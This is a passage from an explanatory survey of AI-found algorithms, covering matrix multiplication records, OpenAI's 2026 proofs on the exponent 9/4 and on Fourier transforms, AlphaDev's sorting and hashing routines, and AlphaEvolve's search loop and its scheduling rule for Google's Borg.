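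The complex numbers were a more serious drawback. Davis pointed out that they could make the method require more computation than Strassen's on real matrices. In June 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed them in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They used the fact that AB equals (AU)(U⁻¹B) for any invertible matrix U. Changes of coordinates like this turn one method into another with the same number of multiplications. Using the symmetries in AlphaEvolve's method and some "educated guesses", they found a change that left only rational coefficients. The resulting method requires halving, so it doesn't work modulo 2, but it works for real numbers and has the exponent 2.7925.

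Fast methods also tend to magnify rounding errors, because they add large quantities and later cancel them. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) give a variant whose error bound grows as n^2.386, compared with n^2.628 for their first rational version and n^2.772 for Strassen's method. Strassen's method has the better bound if the size of the inputs is measured by their largest entry, but the new variant was nearly always more accurate in tests on random matrices.

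The record for multiplying ordinary 4 × 4 matrices is still 48 multiplications, according to the Université de Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, an entry in an online catalogue of such methods. In *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, Epoch AI lists finding a method with 47 as an unsolved problem and considers it unlikely that 48 is the minimum.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Record before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor, 2022 | Record in late 2026 |
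|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 × 4 | ordinary | 49 | 49 | 48 (AlphaEvolve; rational version by Dumas and colleagues) |
| 5 × 5 | modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 93 (Moosbauer and Poole) |
| 5 × 5 | ordinary | 98 | 98 | 93 (Moosbauer and Poole) |
| 6 × 6 | ordinary | 160 | no new record | 153 (Moosbauer and Poole) |

### What the AI contributed

Someone with a modest computer and the right idea could have found a 47-multiplication method years earlier. Random walks that started from the ordinary method and used no neural network also reached 47, and they found many different schemes. But nobody did it earlier, and Kauers and Moosbauer knew 47 was possible when they announced their results. That knowledge helps in a random search, where it is never clear whether to give up or keep going.

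For 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2, Kauers and Moosbauer could get down only to 97 multiplications from the ordinary method, but they reached 95 within seconds when they started from AlphaTensor's method with 96. For a 4 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 5 matrix modulo 2, they started from the ordinary method and reached 60 multiplications, compared with AlphaTensor's 63. Moosbauer and Poole's 5 × 5 method with 93 multiplications didn't start from an AI result either. Their 6 × 6 record depended a good deal on human judgement, since they noticed a repeated pattern in their methods with 157 multiplications and used it to choose a better starting point.

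AlphaTensor's solutions also led its own team to a new method for multiplying a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose entries change sign when mirrored across the diagonal). The researchers saw a pattern in the solutions for small sizes, extended it to every size and proved that the resulting method works. It needs about n²/2 multiplications for an n × n matrix, half as many as the best earlier method.

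The case for crediting AI is somewhat stronger for the 48-multiplication method, though the credit is disputed. Epoch AI calls AlphaEvolve's method the first of its kind. Dumas and colleagues point out that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar method using complex numbers in 2024, found with least squares, a conventional numerical technique. They add that Kaporin's version, unlike AlphaEvolve's, can't be rewritten without complex numbers.

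The choice of search space probably mattered as much as the quality of the search. AlphaTensor could use only whole-number coefficients. A flip-graph search modulo 2 can't produce coefficients of one half, even after lifting, because one half doesn't exist modulo 2. Neither could have found the published form of the rational method with 48 multiplications. Kaporin and AlphaEvolve both searched complex coefficients, which few others had tried.

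Flip graphs needed a few minutes on a laptop, while AlphaTensor needed a week on a large cluster. The comparison is not quite fair to AlphaTensor, which learned to handle every format up to 5 × 5 and found up to thousands of methods for each.

### Use in practice

There is little evidence that any of these record methods is used outside research. In *Fast and accurate subcubic matrix multiplication*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) describe a long-standing distrust of the whole family, including Strassen's method, because the savings outweigh the extra additions only for large matrices and the results are less accurate. Going from 49 multiplications to 48 saves only 2%. If the matrices are split down to single numbers, Strassen's method takes about 7n^2.807 operations in total and the more accurate rational method about 12.1n^2.7925. The rational method needs fewer operations only when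 n exceeds roughly 10¹⁶. Real programs stop splitting much earlier and use an ordinary routine for the remaining blocks, so these counts don't predict running times, but they show how small the benefit of saving one multiplication can be.

Fawzi and colleagues got a practical speedup by changing AlphaTensor's reward to measured running time on a particular chip, using matrices of size 8,192 cut into 16 blocks. The fastest methods it found outperformed both the standard routine and two rounds of Strassen's algorithm. They used as many multiplications as Strassen's and more additions, but the compiler could combine those additions efficiently. A method tuned for a GPU did less well on Google's own chip, and vice versa.

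The small records haven't produced the best exponent for matrices of realistic size either. *Towards Faster Feasible Matrix Multiplication by Trilinear Aggregation* credits the previous best, 2.7734, to a method Victor Pan published in 1982, and lowers it to 2.7732. Both figures are below the 2.7925 that follows from AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications and the 2.778 that follows from AlphaTensor's 47. For arbitrarily large matrices, OpenAI released a preprint in November 2026 with a partly machine-checked proof that the best possible exponent is 9/4. Maier (2026) discusses the proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

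## Faster algorithms in theory: the AI proofs of 2026

Records such as 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices each concern a single matrix size. Theorists care more about the matrix multiplication exponent, written ω (omega), which is the smallest power of n that describes how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n increases without limit. Strassen's method shows that ω is at most about 2.81. It can't be below 2, because any method must produce all n² entries of the answer. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, and the computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he wanted that answer "because it's beautiful".

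AI helped lower the best known upper bound on ω in two very different ways in 2026. In August, a team using AlphaEvolve reduced it by less than 0.0002. By October, proofs from OpenAI's models had reduced it by a further 0.12, and in November another proof showed that the bound cannot be lowered further.

### Tuning an old method

For about 40 years, every record came from the laser method. It starts from a small tensor that takes few multiplications, combines many copies of it and extracts matrix products from the result. The more it extracts, the lower the bound on ω. In the latest version, choosing what to extract is a numerical optimization problem, and every valid set of parameters gives a valid bound. A higher recursion level can give a better bound, but the optimization problem grows very quickly with the level. The 2025 record of 2.371339 used level 3 and about 25,000 parameters.

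Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, reached level 4, with nearly 7 million parameters. They rewrote the calculation to run in parallel on a GPU and solved it with gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. This lowered the bound by about 0.000097. They then used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the optimization program. Each version ran for about five hours on one GPU, starting from its parent's best solution, and was scored by the bound it reached. The final bound was 2.371177, a total reduction of 0.000162, about 60% of which came before AlphaEvolve was used. The team recalculated the result in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors.

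Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent saves about 0.2% of the operations for matrices with a million rows. That is still comparable to most improvements since 1990. Dupont and colleagues thought their approach might yield further modest gains, but that larger ones would probably need new mathematical ideas.

### From polynomials to an exponent of 9/4

OpenAI's models supplied such ideas within two months. OpenAI reported a bound of 2.258 in late September, and then a 13-page proof, dated 2 October, that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. For matrices with a million rows, again ignoring constants, this exponent means about a fifth as many operations as August's.

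The proof starts from polynomial multiplication. Multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each takes a² multiplications by the school method. But the product has only 2a − 1 coefficients, so its values at 2a − 1 points determine it. An algorithm can therefore evaluate both polynomials at those points, multiply the two values at each point and find the polynomial that fits the results. Evaluating and fitting need only additions and multiplications by fixed constants, which don't count here, so the total is 2a − 1 multiplications.

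Multiplying a number by a polynomial with b coefficients is the same calculation as multiplying it by a list of b numbers, which is a very thin matrix product. Such thin products combine into matrix products of every shape, so the question is how much matrix multiplication one fast polynomial product can yield.

Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, give a short version of the argument. For polynomials with a and b coefficients, they define a number P(a, b) that measures the yield. It is the same whichever polynomial comes first, and P(1, b) = b. Two conversions from the OpenAI proof determine how fast it grows:

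- Two products of a polynomial f with polynomials of b coefficients can stand in for one product with b + 1 coefficients and one with b − 1. This means that each extra coefficient adds no more to P than the one before.
- One product of f, which has a coefficients, with a polynomial of 4a − 1 coefficients can stand in for three products with a coefficients each. The lowest and highest coefficients carry two of them, and a third fits in between with the help of a variable that shrinks to zero. So P(a, 4a − 1) is at least 3P(a, a).

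Lengthening one polynomial from a to about 4a coefficients therefore adds at least 2P(a, a) in about 3a steps. The early steps add the most, so the first adds at least about 2/(3a) of P(a, a). Lengthening the other polynomial adds as much again. Adding one coefficient to both increases P(a, a) by a fraction of at least about 4/(3a), so P(a, a) grows at least about as fast as a^(4/3). The yield also cannot exceed (2a − 1)^(3/ω), because polynomial multiplication takes few multiplications. For large a, the yield can stay within this limit only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, which gives ω ≤ 9/4.

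All these products share the polynomial f, but a matrix multiplication method needs products with separate inputs. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the laser method keeps at most one product for each shared input. The OpenAI proof keeps all of them with five times the computation, a constant factor that doesn't affect the exponent. Doğan and colleagues apply this step without the polynomials to a tensor that Strassen described in the 1980s and get a bound below 2.3212, which is lower than any the laser method had achieved.

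Lean has confirmed the October bound for matrices of complex numbers. But the proof is non-constructive, meaning it shows that suitable algorithms exist without giving one.

### The human versions

Within weeks, mathematicians supplied much of what was missing. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) extended the bound to every field (any number system with the four usual operations), including arithmetic modulo 2. They also showed by hand that polynomials with two coefficients each give an exponent below 2.74, which is already better than Strassen's. For some rectangular matrices, the method is essentially as good as possible. It multiplies an n² × n matrix by an n × n² one in barely more than n⁴ steps, and any method needs at least n⁴ steps to write out the n⁴ entries of the answer.

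Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the same ingredients can give a bound below 9/4. Their proof relies on a function they constructed. They noted that if this function matched a genuine property of tensors, ω would be exactly 9/4, but they couldn't tell whether it did.

Two computer scientists independently turned the proof into explicit algorithms, in Shpilka (2026), *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass (2026), *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. Suppose a polynomial A has to be multiplied by c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on. Pass multiplies A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the polynomials' variable. Shifting each result by one more power of z than the one before and adding them all cancels the middle terms, leaving AP₁ minus zᶜ times the product of A and the last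 polynomial. If c is large enough, these two terms don't overlap, so AP₁ can be read directly, and the differences then give the other products. The gap between the two terms has room for part of one more product, so c multiplications give c + 2 results, though each multiplication involves a polynomial that is one coefficient longer.

The exponent approaches 9/4 only as c grows, but the gain from each use of the trick, 2/c, then shrinks towards zero. Pass compensates by repeating the trick in many variables and over many rounds. The construction can get close to an exponent of 2.367 with c = 10 and 2.261 with c = 100. Pass describes the algorithm as "galactic" because the constants hidden by the O notation are enormous.

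### Why the exponent is no lower

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that ω is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) found this more shocking than the upper bound. He had never expected proving that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in the field. Earlier lower bounds had reached only a constant multiple of n², such as 2.5n², which is too weak to show that ω exceeds 2.

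Maier outlines the proof, which is by contradiction. An algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 could be used to shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating the process would eventually make the networks smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such algorithm can exist. The number 9/4 comes from geometry. The proof gives each tensor a "price" that behaves like a distance, and the three indices that matrix multiplication shares form a triangle. The critical case has three equal arms joining the corners to a point in the middle.

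Lean has confirmed that the exponent is 9/4 over every field for programs that add, subtract and multiply. The written theorem also allows division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent over infinite fields. The paper also gives a lower bound, which Lean did not check, of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for multiplying n × n matrices of any size. For n = 1,024 this bound is about 3 million, whereas Strassen's method uses 282 million, so the theorem does not rule out much better methods at practical sizes.

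### Fourier transforms

The discrete Fourier transform breaks a signal of n samples into its frequencies. Phones, MRI scanners and audio software compute it with the fast Fourier transform (FFT), published in 1965, which takes about n log n operations. In October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) operations. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) reports that ε is 10⁻¹³. For a million samples, that saves less than one operation in a trillion.

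A proof released on the same day as the lower bound for ω went much further. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the proof concerns linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. In this model the Fourier transform takes about n√log n steps, and no circuit can do substantially better. The faster method begins with the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a simpler relative of the Fourier transform that uses only plus and minus signs. It processes many inputs together, then uses a polynomial that gives the exact result in almost every position. The polynomial's degree grows only with the square root of the number of stages in the transform, which explains the square root in the step count. The other positions are known in advance, and interpolation corrects them.

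Lean has confirmed both the upper and lower bounds. The blogger Ikesan rebuilt the formal proof in about four hours and checked that the software rejected a false version with a different exponent.

The practical benefit is still small. Maier estimates that a flawless program would run at most four to five times as fast on a million samples, because log n is then about 20 and √log n about 4.5. This estimate leaves out constant factors, which the proof doesn't specify. The model also ignores the time spent moving data, which dominates the running time of real FFT programs.

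### Integer multiplication and its constants

Fast programs for multiplying very large integers also use the FFT. They split each number into a list of digits, apply the transform to both lists, multiply the results point by point, apply the inverse transform and propagate the carries. In 2021, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published an algorithm that takes O(n log n) steps for n-bit numbers, and many experts thought no algorithm could be faster. The AI-found algorithm builds on theirs.

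In *What AI math is like* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explains where the saving comes from. The algorithm uses a transform whose length is a product of different primes, so it can arrange the values in a grid with one dimension for each prime and carry out a smaller transform along each dimension. The smaller transforms consist largely of "butterflies", steps that combine two values. Doing the butterflies in k dimensions at once amounts to a k-dimensional Walsh transform, and the new algorithm can do a large batch of Walsh transforms slightly faster than one at a time.

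Getting even a slight saving is hard. Two k-dimensional Walsh transforms normally take 2k rounds of butterflies in total. In Buterin's first illustration, the two transforms swap places partway through, but making their data compatible again cancels the apparent saving of two rounds. The method saves work only when k is large and the batch is huge. Large k requires very long numbers, because each dimension needs its own prime. The ten smallest primes multiply to about 6.5 billion, so even a ten-dimensional grid has at least that many points.

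The gain is also minute. The running time is O(n(log n)^(1−ε)), and Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, gives ε as 2⁻¹⁸². For a trillion-bit number, log n is about 40. Ignoring constant factors, the running time would be 1% below n log n only if log n had more than 10⁵² digits.

Harvey nevertheless calls the improvement "gobsmackingly enormous". The theoretical gains since 1971 had all been smaller than a factor of log log n, and (log n)^ε eventually outgrows log log n for any positive ε. After two weeks of study, Harvey considered the bound plausible but had not checked most of the proof, and knew of no Lean version as of 20 October.

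### What a galactic algorithm is worth

One argument for these results is that they show what is possible. Cook thought the first Fourier algorithm had no practical value "for now", but saw it as evidence that old assumptions were wrong and suggested that the tiny improvement might grow. Seven weeks later, the saving had grown from (log n)^(10⁻¹³) to (log n)^(1/2). The proofs also contain reusable ideas, such as the step that improved what could be done with Strassen's tensor. A lower bound is useful even without a program to run, because researchers can stop looking for an exponent of 2.24.

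Recht's complaint about growth rates is part of a broader one about applied mathematics. In Recht's view, researchers build a model to solve a real problem, the model creates new puzzles, and researchers then write dozens of papers solving the puzzles and forget the problem. Linear programming, which looks for the best plan when the goal and the limits are all simple weighted sums, shows how far theory and practice can diverge. Its standard algorithm, the simplex method, was one of Edmonds's examples in 1965. It worked well, but nobody could say how good it was by the new standard.

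In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The limit on the number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm depends on how many variables and constraints there are, but not on how many digits the numbers have. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts calls this one of the two big open problems in the field. Companies had routinely solved linear programs for decades without such an algorithm.

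The history of ω supports Recht's doubts about practical use. After decades of falling exponents, Quanta Magazine (2022) still described the record algorithms as purely of theoretical interest, because they beat methods like Strassen's only on impractically large matrices. Maier expects no change to practical computing from the 9/4 result either. The quick progress on Fourier transforms is a better argument that practical versions may follow, but so far it has only reduced the number of steps in a theoretical model of computation, and no one has demonstrated a faster program.

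Attacks on encryption are the most likely exception. Buterin thinks most, but not all, of the recent AI-found algorithms are galactic, and mentions a rumoured attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much internet traffic. For a curve group of size n, the attack would take about n^(1/3) steps, compared with about n^(1/2) for the best general attack. Breaking a typical 256-bit key would then take roughly 2⁸⁵ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, which is still an enormous amount of computation but might be feasible. Anthropic and OpenAI said jointly on 5 December 2026 that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but did not name the affected algorithms.

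## AlphaDev's sorting and hashing routines

The 2026 proofs describe how the amount of computation grows as inputs get larger. In 2023, DeepMind's AlphaDev instead searched for short machine code that sorts three, four or five numbers. LLVM, an open-source collection of compilers and programming tools, added the routines to its C++ library, so people can compare how much faster the routines themselves are with how much time they save in real sorting jobs.

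### Why tiny sorts matter

Most general sorting programs divide the list into smaller pieces. Quicksort, the best-known method, picks one number as a "pivot", moves smaller numbers to one side of it and larger numbers to the other, and then sorts each side the same way. Sorting a million numbers produces many thousands of pieces with only a few numbers each, so libraries usually have special routines for them. LLVM's code has separate routines for pieces of three, four and five numbers, and uses a simple older method for pieces of 6 to 23. It also uses the three-number routine to help choose pivots, calling it once for a piece of 24 to 128 numbers and four times for anything longer.

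### The assembly game

Like AlphaTensor, AlphaDev played a single-player game. It wrote its routines in assembly language, the readable form of machine code, and was rewarded for correctness and speed. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) explains that AlphaDev runs the unfinished program on a set of test inputs after each new instruction. Its neural network then uses the program so far and the resulting contents of the registers and memory to suggest the next instruction.

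Sorting routines for very short lists are easy to check for correctness. If a routine only compares and copies numbers, its behavior depends only on their relative order. Three numbers can be ordered in 13 ways, including ties, so 13 tests are enough to check a routine that sorts three numbers.

Speed is harder to score because other activity on a computer can make a program look slower than it is. Such activity rarely makes a program look faster, so the researchers ran each timing test many times on several machines and used a result near the fast end. Timing every candidate this way would have taken too long, so AlphaDev's network learned to separately predict an unfinished program's correctness and running time. The search relied on these predictions, and the researchers had to time less than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

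The routines that sort exactly three, four or five numbers contain no jumps, so shorter programs are usually faster, and the reward penalized length. Routines that accept a varying number of items need jumps, so for those the reward was based on running time. Training took at most two days on up to 16 cores of Google's AI chips, with up to 512 copies of AlphaDev playing games on other chips.

### One instruction saved

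AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the usual jump-free method. That method is a sorting network, a fixed series of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. Each step takes four instructions: one copies a number to a spare register, one compares the pair, and two are conditional copies, which take effect only if the comparison came out a certain way. Three steps take 12 instructions, and loading and storing the three numbers takes another six, for a total of 18.

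In this example, registers A, B and C start with the numbers 9, 5 and 2. Both programs first sort B and C, so that A = 9, B = 2 and C = 5. The table traces the remaining instructions, with T as the spare register. The right-hand column uses the version of the shortcut in LLVM's library.

| Step | Sorting network | With AlphaDev's shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy A to T (T = 9) | Copy A to T (T = 9) |
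| 2 | Compare C with A | Compare C with A |
| 3 | If C is smaller, copy C to A (A = 5) | If C is smaller, copy C to T (T = 5) |
| 4 | If C was smaller, copy T to C (C = 9) | If C was smaller, copy A to C (C = 9) |
| 5 | Copy A to T (T = 5) | (not needed) |
| 6 | Compare B with A | Compare B with T |
| 7 | If B is smaller, copy B to A (A = 2) | If B is no larger, copy B to A (A = 2) |
| 8 | If B was smaller, copy T to B (B = 5) | If B was no larger, copy T to B (B = 5) |

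After step 4, the shortcut leaves 9 in A, where the smallest number belongs. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, describe this kind of step as looking like a mistake. The shortcut is safe because B and C are already in order. If C is smaller than A, then B is too, so step 7 always replaces A with B. In general, whenever B is no larger than C, the smallest of the three is the smaller of A and B.

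An ordinary compiler would not find this saving because, as Ullrich and Hack point out, the standard methods for removing surplus copies don't determine which of several numbers is smallest.

AlphaDev reduced the program for sorting five numbers from 46 instructions to 42, but only matched the existing 28 instructions for four numbers. A variant of the system saved three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight.

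### From 70% to 1.7%

Mankowitz and colleagues translated the routines into C++ for LLVM's library. They reported that sorting became up to 70% faster for sequences of five numbers, but only about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000.

Amdahl's law explains the gap. If the small sorts ran 1.7 times as fast and the whole job ran 1.7% faster, the small sorts took up about 4% of the original time. The true share was probably somewhat larger, because 70% was the best-case speedup. Most of the remaining time is spent comparing numbers with pivots and moving them, which happens many times before the pieces are small.

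Ullrich and Hack timed several routines for sorting three numbers, both alone and inside larger sorting programs. Merge sort, in the last column, sorts pieces separately and then merges them. Each time is for a complete test, in milliseconds, so times are comparable only within a column.

| Three-number routine | Alone | In quicksort | In merge sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, with jumps | 27.7 | 829 | 1,362 |
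| Handwritten, with swaps | 6.6 | 778 | 1,318 |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 | 787 | 1,297 |
| Neri's best | 7.1 | 776 | 1,220 |
| Ullrich and Hack's best | 5.8 | 759 | 1,223 |

AlphaDev's routine was about four times as fast as the one with jumps when each ran alone, but it cut quicksort's total time by only 5%.

The same measurements suggest that the saved instruction contributed little to the speedup. AlphaDev's routines removed the jumps in LLVM's old ones and also added the shortcut. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both changes for the speedup but don't separate their effects. In the first two columns, the compiler turned the handwritten version with swaps into 18 instructions without jumps, as in an ordinary sorting network, and these ran slightly faster than AlphaDev's 17. LLVM could therefore probably have had most of the gain by adopting a known technique, but according to Mankowitz and colleagues,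 nobody had changed these routines in over a decade.

### Replies without a neural network

Mankowitz and colleagues also said that no program for sorting three numbers could have fewer than 17 instructions. They based this on a brute-force search of roughly 10³² programs that took more than three days. Within two months, Neri (2023) published two counterexamples in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

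The first counterexample has 14 instructions and uses a loop. It puts the first two numbers in order and compares the larger with the third. If those two are in the wrong order, it swaps them and repeats the loop. The program is shorter but doesn't always run in fewer steps, since an input that needs a second pass takes 20. The second counterexample has 15 instructions and no jumps. It compares all three pairs, combines the results into one number, and uses that number to look up, in a stored table of 24 entries, where each input belongs.

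So the claim was wrong as written, but Ullrich and Hack confirmed a narrower version for programs that use only copies, comparisons and conditional copies. Their minimum of 11 instructions excludes the six that load and store the numbers, so it matches AlphaDev's 17. Neri's programs use other instructions, which Ullrich and Hack presume the AlphaDev team's search had left out.

Neri also wrote a plain C++ version, which recent compilers turn into 18 instructions. It ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's assembly code, depending on the compiler and processor. Neri thought that someone had very likely written the same code before. In Ullrich and Hack's timings, Neri's code was slower than AlphaDev's when run alone but faster inside both larger programs. The differences are small enough that the surrounding code can change which is faster. AlphaDev's three-number program is shorter than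 good handwritten code but not clearly faster.

Ullrich and Hack's own search, which uses no learning, starts with all six orderings of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and applies each new instruction to all of them at once. If two unfinished programs leave the registers in the same state for every ordering, the search keeps only one. It drops a program that has erased one of the numbers, or that has too few instructions left to finish sorting some ordering. It prefers the programs that leave the fewest different arrangements, since a useful swap reduces that number.

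On a notebook computer, the fastest version of this search found a program for sorting three numbers in about a tenth of a second, while AlphaDev took six minutes. Four numbers took 2.4 seconds, compared with half an hour for AlphaDev, and five took 11 minutes, compared with about 17 hours. The AlphaDev times are those its team reported, because its code was not public. The fastest version also discards unpromising programs so aggressively that it can miss the shortest. A slower search, which kept every program that might still lead to a shorter one, took two weeks to prove that sorting four numbers takes at least 20 instructions, again not counting loads and stores. The ordinary network of five swaps already has 20, so AlphaDev could not have shortened it.

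Ullrich and Hack timed all 5,602 shortest programs for sorting three numbers. The slowest took almost twice as long as the fastest, although they all have the same number of instructions. They also searched for programs using instructions that directly return the smaller or larger of two numbers. The best three-number program of this kind had only eight instructions and took 21% less time than their best one with conditional copies.

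Ullrich and Hack used search rules specific to sorting, and they had AlphaDev's results as a target. AlphaDev was more general, and also produced a routine for decoding whole numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. The routine was about three times as fast as the human-written version used for comparison. AlphaDev's developers checked it on 80 typical inputs, which is much weaker evidence of correctness than an exhaustive test.

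Mankowitz and colleagues had themselves compared AlphaDev with a simpler method, a random search adapted from STOKE. Starting from an empty program, the random search failed to find the best routines for sorting three to five numbers. Starting from a good existing program, it found routines as short as AlphaDev's with less computation. For routines that accept varying numbers of items, AlphaDev found faster programs after trying at most 12 million, while the random search tried up to 31 trillion. The random search had to use program length to estimate speed, and length is a poor guide to speed when a program has jumps.

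Neither Neri nor Ullrich and Hack tested these variable-length routines, so their results do not contradict AlphaDev's advantage there. That advantage was modest, with routines optimized for running time taking 4% to 6% less time than the human versions.

### The routines in LLVM today

Marco Gelmi, one of AlphaDev's developers, submitted the sorting routines to LLVM in January 2022, more than a year before the paper appeared. According to LLVM's record of the code review, the routines sorted random integers faster on Intel, AMD and Arm processors in tests of up to 262,144 numbers. One commenter asked for more tests on other kinds of data.

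The routines have since remained in place through a rewrite of the code around them. LLVM's change log shows that its developers simplified the sorting code in August 2024, withdrew the change in September because it slowed sorting, and restored it in October. Klauser (2024), in *Reapply "Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"*, restored the change because, although it seemed to slow sorting on small inputs, it also fixed an earlier slowdown on larger ones. The developers thus accepted a possible loss of speed on short lists, where AlphaDev had brought the largest gains, in order to sort longer lists faster.

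A version of the code from after January 2025 still uses AlphaDev's shortcut, once in the routine for three numbers and three times in the routine for five. The routine for four numbers is an ordinary network of five swaps. All three routines sort only built-in number types, in the usual ascending or descending order. Routines with jumps still sort text and more complex records. LLVM's *Libc++ 24.0.0 Release Notes*, a draft for the next version, lists no change to this sorting function, so the routines are very probably still in use.

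Replacing a sorting algorithm can save much more time than shortening a small part of it. According to LLVM's *Libc++ 21.0.0 (In-Progress) Release Notes*, a related sorting function became up to 10 times as fast on floating-point numbers after it switched to radix sort, a much older method that distributes numbers by their digits instead of comparing them.

### Hashing in Abseil

AlphaDev also produced a faster routine for hashing, which turns a key, such as a user name, into a value that a program uses to find the matching data. Mankowitz and Michi report that it was 30% faster for keys of 9 to 16 bytes. Google released it in 2023 in Abseil, its open-source C++ library, and Mankowitz and Michi estimate that programs use it trillions of times a day.

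The hashing result is harder to assess than the sorting ones. The announcement doesn't explain how the team measured the 30%, or how much time the change saves in whole programs. Hashing also has no single correct output to test against. A good hash function rarely gives two keys the same value, because such collisions slow lookups. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that a search could score both collisions and speed, but the announcement gives a figure only for speed.

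## AlphaEvolve and the savings Google reports

DeepMind had to train AlphaDev's neural network specifically to write short assembly programs. AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses general-purpose language models instead and can work on any code that another program can score. Google has used it on the software and chips in its data centres, and reports savings for whole systems as well as speedups of single components. Nearly all of the figures come from Google.

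### One round of the search

A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program and an evaluator, which can return several scores. Comments in the program mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed. The marked code can be very crude at first, such as a function that always returns the same number.

Google DeepMind described the rest of the process in a 2025 white paper. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database to improve and a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. The user can add background, such as equations or research papers. To get more varied suggestions, AlphaEvolve also changes the wording of the prompt at random and has a language model write extra instructions, which evolve in a separate database.

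A Gemini model then proposes edits, each pairing a piece of existing code with its replacement. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast, for most of the ideas and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. In one illustration, the program trains an image-recognition neural network that has reached 86% accuracy. The model suggests adding layers and switching to another training rule, and the evaluator trains the new network to see whether it does better.

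Evaluation can take about 100 hours of computing per candidate, so it usually happens in stages. A new program starts with a small, easy test, and only programs that do well go on to harder ones. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity. Scoring programs on several measures often helps even if the user cares about only one, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples.

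Finally, AlphaEvolve adds the program and its scores to the database. If the database kept only the highest-scoring programs, it would soon fill up with near copies of one program. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve uses ideas from two older methods. One keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best of each length, and the other divides the programs into "islands" that evolve separately.

The developers tested AlphaEvolve's design by switching off parts of it. On a matrix multiplication task, results got worse when they removed the background from the prompt, used only a small model, or gave the model the original program every time instead of its improved descendants. The last test suggests that building on earlier results works better than asking a model the same question repeatedly. That test didn't compare AlphaEvolve with a search that uses no language model.

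### What changed from FunSearch

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used FunSearch on the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points of a grid as possible with no three in a line. A fixed program added points one at a time, and FunSearch evolved only the function that set the order in which points were tried. In an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension, it found a set of 512 points, more than anyone had found before.

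| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Candidates needed | About a million | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger language model | None | Better results |

Davis doubted the claim about languages after finding no sign that AlphaEvolve had evolved code in any language but Python. But the white paper includes a circuit written in Verilog, a language for designing chips, and later work used C++.

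FunSearch's developers evolved and tested its bin-packing rules on items whose sizes followed particular statistical patterns. According to *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025), the rules fail to generalize to other versions of the problem. This weakness matters for practical use. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had suggested that such rules might help schedule computing jobs, and Google's first large saving from AlphaEvolve came from a job-scheduling problem.

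### A scheduling rule for Borg

Borg is the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processor cores are idle, those cores are "stranded", because no other job fits. Borg therefore has to pack jobs so that they use up both resources together.

AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that scores each machine able to take a job. Let c be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule it found, starting from the one Google was using, gives the machine a score of

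−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Borg picks the machine with the highest score, though other goals also affect its choice. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule also favours machines on which the job would use both resources evenly.

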